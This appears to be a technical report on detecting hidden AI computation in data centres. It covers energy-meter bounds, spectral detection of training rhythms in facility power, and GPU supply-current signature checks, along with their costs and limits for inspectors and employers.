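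They also tested whether real hidden work could escape a check on total energy. They compared two runs that performed the same declared operations in the same ten seconds, one of which also did hidden work. Both used nearly the same energy, so the check accepted the run with hidden work, even though its hidden operations equalled 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. The check failed because the two runs processed different data, and the verifier had no independent knowledge of how much energy processing that data should have taken. Re-running the declared work on the real data would address this.

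In that test the declared work used about 22 per cent of the chip's capacity, and the formula allowed up to 0.72 at that level. Across all levels, the most a cheat could hide from a meter that also confirms the format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

All these results concern total energy over a period. How the power draw changes during that period may reveal more, particularly about what kind of work is running.

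### How far extra checks reduce the bound

Kimpson and colleagues then added checks and assumptions one at a time. Each row of the table keeps all the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added check or assumption | Main condition | Worst case β* |
|---|---|---|
| Check the declared number format | The declared work really ran, in that format | 1.16 |
| Observe clock speed and memory location | A trustworthy way to observe both | No figure |
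| Re-run the declared work | The energy cost carries over to within 0.05 pJ per operation | 0.34 |
| Assume the hidden work resembles a measured AI workload | It costs at least 2.53 pJ per operation | 0.071 |
| Assume the chip is never in its cold idle state | It keeps a program and its data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The second row has no figure because the researchers had not measured how voltage affects energy use and because an outside verifier has no deployable way to observe the clock. They suggest that the chip could sign its own clock readings, the facility could fix its clock speeds by policy, or an external sensor could pick up the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. None of these methods is ready for use.

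This gap affects every row below it. Re-running a job measures its energy use only at the verifier's clock speed. If the operator ran it at another speed, the voltage may have been different, and the energy per operation could differ by a factor of about 1.5. If the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed, re-running the job reduces the bound only to about 1. A foreign inspector with a meter, a declaration and a laboratory of A100s would therefore be little better off than one who had only checked the number format.

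The figure of 0.34 also depends on how closely the verifier's chips match the operator's. On three more A100s of the same model, all the measured limits agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent, and a match that close would lower the figure to between 0.29 and 0.32. The researchers estimate that it would be about 0.54 if the chips came from different makers.

The largest reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work must be useful. The operations that used the least energy in the tests multiplied zeros, which is useless as hidden work. For a more realistic test, Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, converted its weights to int8 and ran it on real text. In the two configurations they tested, each operation used 2.54 or 3.21 pJ, about five times as much as multiplying zeros, so the same spare energy would power only about a fifth as many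 hidden operations. But two configurations of one layer are a small sample, and the researchers say they have not found the minimum energy needed for useful computation.

The last step has a smaller effect. It excludes the cold state that gave the lowest overhead reading, because a chip working throughout the period can't be in that state. This narrowed the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowered the bound to 0.059. About 70 per cent of that bound comes from uncertainty about overhead, and a trusted direct measurement of overhead could halve the bound to 0.030.

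These numbers also call for caution because they come from one GPU model on one cluster. The researchers read energy use from a counter on the chip, through NVIDIA's NVML software library, because this was a laboratory calibration with nobody cheating. A meter on the power cable would also record power supply losses and electricity used for cooling, which would widen the overhead range. The chip's clock speed barely changed during the tests, so the range for declared work may be wider on a machine whose operator can change that speed.

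### What changes when the cheat is an employee

Nobody has tested these methods against a dishonest employee, so we can only infer how well they would work. The treaty analysis assumes that a single party controls both the approved work and the hidden work. An employee who runs a second program inside a colleague's job does not choose the colleague's data or number format, and so would have less scope to reduce the power that the approved work draws and make room for the hidden program. In a job that the employee submitted personally, they would have almost as much freedom as the dishonest operator in the treaty analysis.

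An employer is also in a better position to re-run jobs. It has the code, data and saved weights, and trade secrets are not an obstacle. It can use the same model of chip or even the same individual chip, which matters because chips of the same model vary. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) reports performance differences averaging 8 per cent, and reaching 22 per cent, between nominally identical GPUs at five computing centres. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a study of H100 and H200 chips, found marked differences between individual chips but less than 5 per cent variation within one chip. The close agreement among a handful of A100s may therefore understate the variation in a large fleet, and an employer would do better to keep a separate energy baseline for each chip.

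Even with a perfect re-run, the formula gives a worst case of about 0.26, because the overhead range would still be 41.2 watts wide. The employer would need to narrow that range too. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that measuring overhead directly would leave an uncertainty of about 8.5 watts. Without any assumption about what the hidden program computes, combining that with a re-run accurate to 0.03 pJ per operation gives a worst case of about 0.11, compared with about 1 for a foreign inspector who can't observe the clock. The 0.11 figure is calculated from A100 data and depends on the employer knowing each chip's clock speed.

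Employers, unlike inspectors, can fix the clock speeds of their own GPUs. This would probably reduce performance somewhat, since a chip normally adjusts its clock to suit its temperature and power limit. An ordinary user may be unable to undo the setting, just as the researchers were unable to control the clock on their cluster, but an employee with host access presumably could. That employee might also be able to falsify the clock speed that the server reports, as with other telemetry, so the company would need to get the reading in a way that the server's administrators cannot alter.

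Overhead has a similar weakness, because someone with host access may control fans and idle settings, and a meter would record the resulting power without showing what caused it. Re-runs are also vulnerable if the suspected employee maintains the machines that perform them. The company could have another team choose the jobs at random and re-run them on servers that the employee's team does not administer.

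The full bound applies to a second program running inside an approved job. If the job ledger instead lists a chip as empty, h is zero and hidden work can only fit within the overhead range. That range could hide int8 multiplication of zeros at about 0.26 of the chip's capacity, but only about 0.05 for work that draws as much power as the Pythia layer. A busy chip would therefore be hard to mistake for an idle one.

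The analysis does not cover false job descriptions, because the derivation assumes that the declared work really ran. The company could still expose a false description by re-running the job and comparing its results as well as its energy use.

Small hidden jobs remain possible even when the bound is fairly low. The secret fine-tuning job from the earlier example needs 6×10^20 operations. Suppose 64 A100s, each with its own perfect meter, are running approved fp16 work. For hidden fp16 work, Kimpson and colleagues give a worst case of 0.66 when the verifier has checked only the format of the declared work, and 0.23 after a re-run at a known clock speed. The fine-tuning job would fit within these bounds in about 13 hours and 36 hours, respectively. A real cheat would probably need longer, but the meters could not rule out these times.

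### Turning meter error into chips

So far we have assumed a perfect meter. Real meters have accuracy classes, which limit how far a reading may be from the true value. The American National Standards Institute lists billing meters that are accurate to within 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 per cent at full load. The international standards have similar classes, plus less exact ones of 1 and 2 per cent, according to powerquality.blog's *Revenue Accurate vs. Revenue Certified/Grade* (2026). The permitted error grows when voltage and current are out of step (a low power factor).

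Data centres also have meters closer to the machines, in the power distribution units that supply each rack of servers. Raritan advertises an accuracy of 0.5 per cent for its PX4 unit, and Eaton's *Metered Outlet Rack PDU* measures each outlet to within 1 per cent. Older equipment may be less accurate. According to Better Buildings' *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (2017), utility meters were typically accurate to within 1 per cent, while those built into distribution units and backup power supplies were accurate only to within a few per cent.

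Expressing these errors in chips requires an estimate of the total power used per GPU, including its supporting equipment. The research group Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, the network and storage, and then by a factor for cooling and electrical losses. Its *Estimation* puts that second factor at an average of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres in 2023. An H100 rated at 700 watts therefore accounts for about 1.45 kilowatts. If we assume a slightly lower 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, the 10,000-GPU cluster draws 14 megawatts. An error of 0.5 per cent is then 70 kilowatts, enough to run 50 GPUs and their supporting equipment.

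Fifty is optimistic for detecting work on idle chips, because an idle server already draws power. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts an H100 at about 100 watts when idle and 700 watts at its rated limit. Power supply losses raise that difference from about 600 watts to 667 watts at the grid connection. An error of 70 kilowatts could therefore hide about 105 GPUs going from idle to fully busy, or slightly fewer if the meter also recorded the extra cooling.

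| Meter error | Power at 14 MW | GPUs at 1.4 kW each | Idle GPUs becoming fully busy, at 667 W each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 kW | 10 | 21 |
| 0.2% | 28 kW | 20 | 42 |
| 0.5% | 70 kW | 50 | 105 |
| 1% | 140 kW | 100 | 210 |
| 2% | 280 kW | 200 | 420 |

The better accuracy classes may be hard to achieve at the building's main supply. Meters on large connections usually rely on transformers to reduce the voltage and current to levels the meter can handle, and these transformers add their own errors. TESCO's *Instrument Transformer Testing Review* (2025) gives 0.3 as the American accuracy class for transformers used in billing. If a 0.2 per cent meter has one transformer for voltage and one for current, each with an independent error of 0.3 per cent, the combined error is a little under 0.5 per cent.

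Some of this error may be constant. A meter that always reads 0.4 per cent high would still show a change from one hour to the next, so a company that compares new readings with old ones might detect fewer than 50 extra GPUs. But this works only if the company can predict how much power the approved jobs should have used, which is much harder than measuring their actual use.

In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) used measurements from eight-GPU H100 servers to build a statistical model that estimates a server's power draw from the number of operations it performs. Its predictions were wrong by 11.4 per cent on average, even though nobody was trying to hide computation. Estimates from the manufacturer's power rating were wrong by 27 to 37 per cent, partly because even demanding training runs drew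 no more than 76 per cent of the rating on average. An error of 11.4 per cent across the whole cluster would be 1.6 megawatts, enough to run about 1,140 GPUs at 1.4 kilowatts each. Some errors would cancel across many different jobs, but not if most of the cluster were running one large job.

A building meter also records power used by equipment other than GPUs. In a newer analysis, Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with NVIDIA's GB200 systems draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs at peak operation, so the GPUs account for about 41 per cent of the total. The rest includes cooling, whose power use may change with the weather.

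None of these figures is a bound on hidden compute for a whole facility, and Kimpson and colleagues do not provide one. They leave open how to combine the limits for many chips behind shared power and cooling. Declared work can vary from chip to chip, and the operator can choose how to distribute it. Multiplying 0.059 by 10,000 therefore does not show that a building meter could rule out anything larger than 590 GPUs' worth of hidden work. The figure of 50 GPUs covers only the meter's own error, and uncertainty about energy per operation adds to it.

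Metering each server separately avoids much of this difficulty. An eight-GPU H100 server has a maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts, so a 1 per cent error at the outlet is at most about 100 watts. A single H100 adds about 600 watts when it goes from idle to full load. The company could also compare the sum of its rack meters with the main meter, a check that Better Buildings recommends for finding faulty equipment. This would expose the rack readings if they were falsified by a large amount, but it would probably miss a false reading for one server, whose entire draw is less than 0.1 per cent of 14 megawatts.

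If the secret fine-tuning job ran at full load on 64 H100s that should have been idle, it would add about 43 kilowatts to the cluster's draw. This is 0.3 per cent of the total, which is within the error of a building meter accurate to 0.5 per cent. At the rack, each of the eight servers would draw more than 5 kilowatts above its idle level, which even a poor meter would register. If the same work ran inside approved jobs on busy servers, the rack meters would be just as accurate, but to detect it the company would again have to know how much energy the approved work should have used.

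## Recognising a training run from the rhythm of a building's power

A large training run makes a building's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. A meter that takes several readings a second can record this rhythm, whereas total energy use reveals little about what kind of work is running. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) showed that software can find the rhythm in simulated readings from a whole facility, and usually still can when the operator tries to disguise it.

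The method tests whether a site that has declared only other work is carrying out a large training run. An AI developer trains models all the time, so it would have the harder task of determining whether each rhythm belongs to an approved run.

### Why thousands of GPUs rise and fall together

Large training runs are synchronous, meaning that the GPUs exchange results at every step and none can start the next step until the exchange has finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports that a GPU can draw close to its rated power while it computes and close to its idle power while it communicates. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power drops by 80 per cent within milliseconds.

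The swings add up because all the GPUs pause at once. If 10,000 GPUs each swing by 200 watts in step, the building's power draw swings by 2 megawatts. If they varied by the same amount independently, most of the variation would cancel, and the total would typically vary by about 20 kilowatts.

A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. A steady rhythm appears as a narrow peak, so a training run that repeats its cycle once a second produces a peak at 1 hertz (Hz). In readings from a large production run, Choukse and colleagues found the variation concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) shows a slower example, a GPU whose training cycle repeats about every 20 seconds (0.05 Hz).

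Inference also makes power vary, but usually without a steady rhythm. Users send requests at different times, each server keeps adding and removing requests as it generates text, and separate copies of a model don't wait for each other. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes demand as highly variable for training and moderately variable for inference.

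### How the detector follows a moving line

The rhythm of a real training run drifts. One slow GPU delays all the others, and an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the run for seconds to hours. A test for a sharp peak at one fixed frequency fails when the peak shifts, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave searches that tracks a peak as its frequency changes.

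The detector first turns the meter readings into a spectrogram, which shows how the power spectrum changes over time. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies about 0.06 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequency bands, or bins, between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.

The next step is a contrast map, which measures how far each bin stands out from the others in its frame:

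L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

S(k, j) is the strength of the variation in bin k during frame j, and M(j) is the median strength across all the bins in that frame. A bin 20 times as strong as the median has a contrast of about 3. Comparing bins only within a frame prevents a general rise in the building's activity from looking like a line.

The detector then searches for the path through the map, one bin per frame, that has the highest total contrast without jumping around too much. The score is:

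V = (1 ÷ N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

N is the number of frames, and k_j is the bin that the path occupies in frame j. The first sum adds up the contrast along the path. The second counts the bins the path moves between frames, and λ, which the researchers set at 1, is the penalty for each bin moved. A bright line that drifts slowly still scores well because the added contrast outweighs the penalty. Random fluctuations also produce bright spots, but these spots rarely form a smooth path.

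The detector raises an alarm when V exceeds about 0.91, which corresponds to a path about 2.5 times as strong as the median, after penalties. The researchers set this threshold by scoring many simulated traces that contained no large training run and choosing the value that 1 per cent of them would exceed.

### Results in simulation

Kimpson and colleagues had no power measurements from a real multi-GPU facility, so they simulated the data. For training, they used a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which based the model's settings on published measurements. Each simulated training run alternates between computing and communicating, completing 0.5 to 1.5 cycles per second. It computes for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle and draws about 30 per cent less power while it communicates. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson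 and colleagues built their own inference model, which they did not check against measured traces.

One large training run accounted for 90 per cent of the AI workload's peak power. Four smaller training runs shared 5 per cent, and four fine-tuning jobs shared the other 5 per cent. In the comparison traces, inference replaced the large run but the eight small jobs remained. The detector therefore had to find one dominant run at a site where some small-scale training was normal.

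When the operator did not try to hide, the detector found all of the large runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, unless the cadence drifted a great deal, and even then it found at least 96 per cent. The better of two fixed-frequency tests found 98 per cent when the cadence was steady, but only 23 per cent when it typically drifted by 0.4 Hz.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. A meter that averages over one second can't detect a 1 Hz rhythm because each reading covers a complete rise and fall. In the simulations, one-second averaging cut the detection rate to 32 per cent.

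Many data-centre meters are too slow to show the rhythm of a training run. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GPUs, where the monitoring system reads critical electrical equipment at most once every three seconds. Electricity companies often have faster instruments, but an AI developer's employee would have no access to their records. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the phasor measurement units used on transmission grids typically produce 30, 60 or 120 readings a second and work well for oscillations between 0.1 and 2 Hz.

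### What it costs to hide the rhythm

The researchers tested eight ways for an operator to disguise a run by changing the timing of steps, the cadence, the shape of the power swings, the mix of jobs or the amount of work in each step. The detector found at least 95 per cent of runs in 43 of the 46 combinations of strategy and strength. Only extreme variation in the work per step hid most of the five-minute windows, 73 per cent in its strongest form, because it left no steady rhythm to follow.

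Training lasts much longer than five minutes, however, so the researchers also combined the evidence from a full day. They compared each window with 5,000 simulated windows that contained no large run, and calculated p, roughly the share of those that scored at least as high. Each window then contributed a factor:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

An unusually high score gives a factor above 1, and an ordinary one usually gives a factor below 1. The test multiplies the factors as they arrive and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, which keeps the intended false-alarm rate at 0.1 per cent per run however long monitoring continues. It caught 44 per cent of the best-hidden runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day. Most of the remaining 13 per cent would probably never have been detected, because the evidence against them did not grow on average.

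Disguising a run this way also makes training less efficient. In a test with a small language model of 30 million parameters, the strongest disguise required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result, or 81 per cent more with better tuning. Nobody knows whether the penalty would be similar for a leading model.

Nearly doubling the computation may not in itself deter an employee, but it makes the job larger or longer, and so easier to find by counting GPU-hours. The employee could not apply the disguise to colleagues' runs without slowing the runs' learning, which the colleagues would probably notice.

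### Other sources of a steady rhythm

A line in the spectrum shows that something is repeating, but the repetition need not come from training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, inference requests that arrived in regular bursts, and a power controller that kept switching between two levels. When they replaced the single score with three more elaborate classifiers, all three labelled each load as training in at least 97 per cent of traces.

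The controller was based on a real effect. When the load on a single A100 varied, its own power management produced a line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, within the range the detector searches. The researchers suggest keeping a list of known equipment lines for each facility, as gravitational-wave searches do. However, the detector would then ignore a training run with the same cadence as a listed machine. To guard against this, a company could check whether the machine was running at the time.

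Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, analysed about a year of grid-side readings from a 100-megawatt data centre supplied by the American utility Dominion Energy. In July 2025, the power swung by 10 to 15 megawatts at 0.4 Hz. The main oscillation the previous summer was at 0.7 Hz, and the most common one over the year was at 0.2 Hz, which is below the detector's range. Each pattern lasted at least several days.

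These recordings confirm that a strong rhythm can reach a meter outside the building, but they do not validate the detector, because the engineers did not identify the work that produced the lines. The engineers also found that the changing patterns made normal behaviour hard to define. A company with a job ledger could at least look up what had changed on its machines when a line moved.

### Why data centres smooth their power

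The power rhythm that helps an auditor recognise a training run can also damage the electricity grid. If it matches the natural frequency of a turbine shaft or a long transmission line, it can set off growing oscillations. Chatterjee and colleagues list several proposed limits on large loads. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, proposed that power should not repeatedly change by more than 10 megawatts within five seconds. A training run on about 18,000 H100s would reach that limit if each chip's power dropped by 80 per cent of its 700-watt rating. In *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, a presentation for ERCOT, Zhang and Rose (2026) considered a strict rule against oscillation for all large loads.

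Data centres therefore have good reasons to remove the rhythm. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to do it:

| Method | How it works | Main cost | Where a meter might still find the rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler software | Runs pointless calculations when the GPUs would otherwise pause | Wasted energy and slightly slower training | Nowhere, if it fills the pauses completely |
| Power floor built into the GPU | Stops the chip's draw from falling below a set level | Wasted energy | On the supply to the GPUs, but weaker |
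| Energy storage | Charges while the GPUs communicate and discharges while they compute | Equipment, space and battery wear | Between the storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself |

Some software that smooths out these power swings is already in use. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's filler software completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a very large training cluster and slowed the work by less than 3 per cent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar approach, which the company tested on real training jobs.

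The built-in power floor smooths power use less completely. On NVIDIA's GB200, it can be set no higher than 90 per cent of the chip's rated power, and brief peaks can reach 110 per cent, so some variation remains. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, setting the floor at 90 per cent increased energy use by 10.5 per cent.

Energy storage can smooth a training run's power swings without changes to the training software. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype for about $3,500 in parts and tested it on a training load (*Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, 2026). The *EasyRider* design spreads swings that last milliseconds over 30 seconds or more. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they acknowledge that such storage would erase the signal at the building's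 meter.

One employee would struggle to install such storage secretly. Ordinary backup batteries are a poor substitute. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) notes that they typically last only minutes and are not intended for repeated smoothing. But if the company has already installed storage to steady its demand on the grid, that storage will smooth unapproved runs as well as approved ones. Placing a fast meter between the storage and the GPUs solves this problem.

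Moving the meter does not help against filler software, because the filler makes the GPUs themselves draw steady power. An employee with host access might also be able to switch on smoothing that the company already uses. The company could list in the ledger which jobs may use smoothing, and investigate when power is unexpectedly flat. It would also have to account for the filler's energy when it reconciles power with approved work, or legitimate jobs would appear to contain hidden computation.

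Some smoothing comes from the timing of jobs. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of training runs by a few seconds so that their power swings partly cancel. A building meter would then show weaker lines than the individual runs produce, so an auditor could not infer the size of a run from the height of its line.

### Matching lines to approved runs

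An alarm that sounds whenever it detects training would sound almost constantly at an AI laboratory. Kimpson and colleagues recognise this problem for sites that may do some training. They write that identifying which run a line belongs to, and how large that run is, would require measurements of total energy, which place only weak limits on hidden work.

Training software normally records when each step finishes. An outside inspector may not have these records, but the company could use them to calculate the cadence of every approved run, mark the expected lines in the power spectrum and investigate any others. This would match power use to approved jobs by frequency instead of by GPU-hours. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this method, and it would probably work poorly with a single meter for the whole building.

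The main obstacle is that approved runs crowd the spectrum. If eight approved runs have random cadences within the detector's 23 bins, and each line blurs across three bins, a hidden run would overlap an approved line about two-thirds of the time. Longer frames would not help much, because in the simulated runs ordinary variation between steps already makes a 1 Hz line about as wide as one bin. Real lines also have harmonics, weaker copies at multiples of the main frequency, which would take up more of the spectrum.

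Step times could allow a more precise comparison than marking a frequency. The company could use them to predict when each approved run should draw more or less power, subtract that pattern from the meter reading and search the remainder for a hidden run. The subtraction would have to be very accurate, since a small error in the predicted power of a large run could exceed the whole signal of a hidden one. Someone with host access might also falsify the step times, though false times for a large approved run would no longer match the meter reading.

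Fast meters on individual rows or racks would make matching much easier. The ledger lists the jobs that should be on each rack, so each rack would have only a few expected lines, and a large run should produce the same line on every rack it uses. A different line on one of those racks would be worth investigating, as would any steady line on a rack reserved for serving users.

This could expose some false job descriptions that counting GPU-hours misses. In the earlier example, an employee booked a secret fine-tuning job as model testing. But Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference, such as bulk evaluations of a model, may have a rhythm like training's. The company would need power recordings of its own genuine tests to know whether it could tell the two apart.

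To set the threshold, a laboratory would also need power recordings made while no training was running. The simulated threshold applies to a facility dominated by inference, and a laboratory may never have a day without training on which to calibrate a building meter. For a single rack, it could use hours when the ledger lists only inference, preferably after checking that no unapproved job was running.

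### A small fine-tuning job

The detector's threshold already allows for small jobs as part of the normal background. The simulations included four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, each with 1.25 per cent of the AI workload's peak power, or about 125 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000. That is about twice the size of the secret fine-tuning job in the earlier example, which used 64 GPUs.

If the power of a job on one eight-GPU server and that of an approved run on 8,000 GPUs swung by the same proportion, the smaller job's swing would be a thousandth as large in watts. Its line in the spectrum would be a millionth as strong, because strength rises with the square of the swing. It would be almost impossible to detect with a building meter alongside the approved run.

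A fast meter on the server would avoid most of the competing signals, but the rhythm might be faint even there. Kimpson and colleagues found that a single A100 drew about 370 watts during training and varied by only a few watts per cycle, because it had no other GPUs to wait for. Eight GPUs in a server do exchange results, but over fast links, so their pauses may be short. In Ko and Zhu's model, by contrast, power drops by 80 per cent in each fine-tuning cycle, compared with 30 per cent for large-scale training. But the fine-tuning figure comes from a simulation of the early stage, and they expect power to fluctuate much less later.

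On a server that should be empty, the rise in total power would be enough to reveal the job. Rhythm would be more useful on a server that is supposed to be running inference, where a steady rhythm in the power draw might be the only electrical sign that someone is training a model instead. Testing this would require recordings of real fine-tuning and inference on the same kind of server.

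## Checking one chip's current against recordings of approved work

Recordings of training and inference on the same hardware exist for a single GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the current in a GPU's power cable to tell training from inference. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of measurement to flag any activity unlike recordings of approved work. This signature check requires no examples of forbidden work and is closer to what an AI developer needs, but its reliability depends on the quality of the recordings.

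### What a probe on the supply cable picks up

Both studies used an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a GPU on a card that plugs into a server's PCIe expansion slot. The slot supplies only a small part of the card's power, and the rest arrives through a separate cable. The researchers clamped a Rogowski coil around that cable. The coil is a loop of wound wire that produces a voltage when the current in the cable changes, so it measures the current without an electrical connection to the card or help from the server's software.

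The coil responds only to changes faster than about 34 Hz. It cannot measure a steady draw, so it does not replace an energy meter. Software can still track slower changes in the chip's work, because they alter the size of the rapid fluctuations in the current.

The coil also misses any current the card draws through the slot. *PowerSensor3* (2025) points out that measuring the full power of such a card requires a current sensor and a voltage reading for every supply line. Both studies avoided this problem by analysing the pattern of the current rather than its size.

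Many large clusters use the SXM module version of NVIDIA's H200, which is rated at up to 700 watts, compared with 600 for the card. SXM modules draw power from the circuit board they sit on, so there is no cable to clamp a sensor around. A company with these servers would need sensors built into the board's power supply, and neither study tested such sensors.

Each training step runs a forward pass to make predictions, a backward pass to compute how much each weight contributed to the errors, and then an optimiser update to change the weights. Inference runs only forward passes.

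Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. The current goes quiet briefly before the next forward pass begins, probably because the update spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory. Almost all the variation in the current was below 20,000 Hz, and the phases differed most below 200 Hz, so a fairly slow sensor may be enough. Cutting the sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000 lowered the accuracy of their classifier only from 97 to 95 per cent.

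### Telling training from inference

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work. They used 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and recorded each one during inference and during three kinds of training:

- full fine-tuning, which updates every weight
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updates only a small set of added weights
- gradient accumulation, which processes several batches before each update

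The remaining 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle GPU.

The classifier used two random forests. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each of which applies yes-or-no tests learned from labelled examples. The first forest separated AI work from everything else, and the second separated training from inference. Together they were right 97 per cent of the time on models absent from their training data, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing the most common class.

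The researchers then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four kinds of disguise. They retrained the classifier on three kinds at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises. The hardest disguise combined LoRA with a large amount of decoy inference, and the classifier caught only 48 to 88 per cent of the training under it.

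The classifier missed these cases because it summarised each five-second recording as a whole, while the optimiser update filled only about 1 per cent of it. Gargiulo and Kulp's remedy was an extra rule that looks for the update itself:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median)

Both quantities refer to the strength of the current's fluctuations. A steady forward pass gives a depth near 0, while the hidden updates typically gave about 0.68. The rule relabels a recording as training if the dip is deep enough and most of its variation is below 10,000 Hz, which distinguishes an update from a pause. With this rule, the retrained classifier caught the hardest disguise at least 98 per cent of the time. The rule also added some false alarms on recordings that the researchers had not used to set its threshold.

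The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a job would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The secret fine-tuning job from the earlier example would grow from 417 GPU-hours to between 580 and 1,360. The longer run would be easier to notice on chips that should be idle, but not necessarily inside an approved job.

These results come from one GPU, and the inference recordings covered only a model reading prompts, not generating text. Kimpson applied two classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings to new recordings from an H200 NVL. One labelled all the approved prompt-reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time but missed every window of one hidden training run. A company would have to test a borrowed classifier on its own workloads first.

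### Why a laboratory needs a different test

Telling training from inference is of limited use to an AI developer, because the developer allows both. If a server is approved for fine-tuning, the company learns nothing new from a correct report of training. If a server is approved for testing one model, an employee could run a private copy of another, and the classifier would correctly report inference. Cryptocurrency mining would count as non-AI work and not trigger a training alarm. Classifiers that rely on a GPU's built-in counters have the same limitation if they sort work only into these categories.

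To reconcile its records, the company needs to know whether each chip is doing the work the job ledger lists for it. Scher and Thiergart proposed a test of this kind for treaties. An inspector with temporary access to the operator's code would watch approved workloads run, record measurements such as power and network traffic, and later flag anything that departed from the recordings. They argue that this is harder to evade than an ordinary classifier because hidden work has to resemble a particular approved workload, not just look unlike training.

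An older experiment was closer to the employer's situation. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to help computing centres catch users who misuse their machines, citing the case of bitcoin mining on NSF-funded supercomputers. They measured the current supplied to a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and trained software to recognise 12 scientific programs from those measurements. Even with other programs running on the rack, up to 97 per cent of the software's identifications of a given program were correct, and it found 95 per cent of that program's runs. They did not test users who were trying to avoid detection.

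Copos and Peisert noted that 10 to 50 applications make up 60 to 80 per cent of the work at many scientific computing centres, and that these programs change little over time. A modest library of recordings could therefore cover most of such a centre's work. An AI laboratory rewrites its programs constantly, which makes a library much harder to maintain.

### How the signature check works

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The approved work consisted of idling, prefill (reading a prompt) and decode (generating the answer). Prefill is limited by how fast the chip can calculate and decode by how fast it can fetch data from memory, so their current patterns differ.

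The software cuts the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each, such as how the variation is spread across frequencies. It then fits an isolation forest to 680 windows of approved work. An isolation forest is a set of trees (500 in this case) that repeatedly split the data at random values of randomly chosen features. A window that resembles many others takes many splits to separate from them, while an unusual one is soon alone. The score is:

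score = 2^(−h ÷ c)

Here h is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the window, and c is the number expected for a typical window in a sample of that size. A typical window scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as h approaches zero.

Kimpson chose the alarm threshold using a separate threshold set of 340 windows of approved decode and idle, recorded on another day. The threshold is 0.629, the score that 5 per cent of these windows exceed. The fitted windows and the threshold set together make up the reference recording. During monitoring, a new window starts every second, and an alarm begins when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

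Kimpson built the check without using any examples of training. It still flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained hidden training, including those where the training ran as a second program beside approved inference.

Kimpson also ran the check continuously over a day of recordings that contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes and interspersed with approved inference. The check detected all of them. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. In the other 141, the median delay before the alarm was 3.0 seconds. The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work.

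The main advantages of the signature check are that it needs no examples of misuse and can catch misuse that nobody thought of. A classifier that Kimpson trained on labelled examples from the same GPU was almost as accurate. But when the GPU ran unapproved non-AI calculations, the classifier raised no alarm, while the signature check was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. The signature check would presumably flag cryptocurrency mining too.

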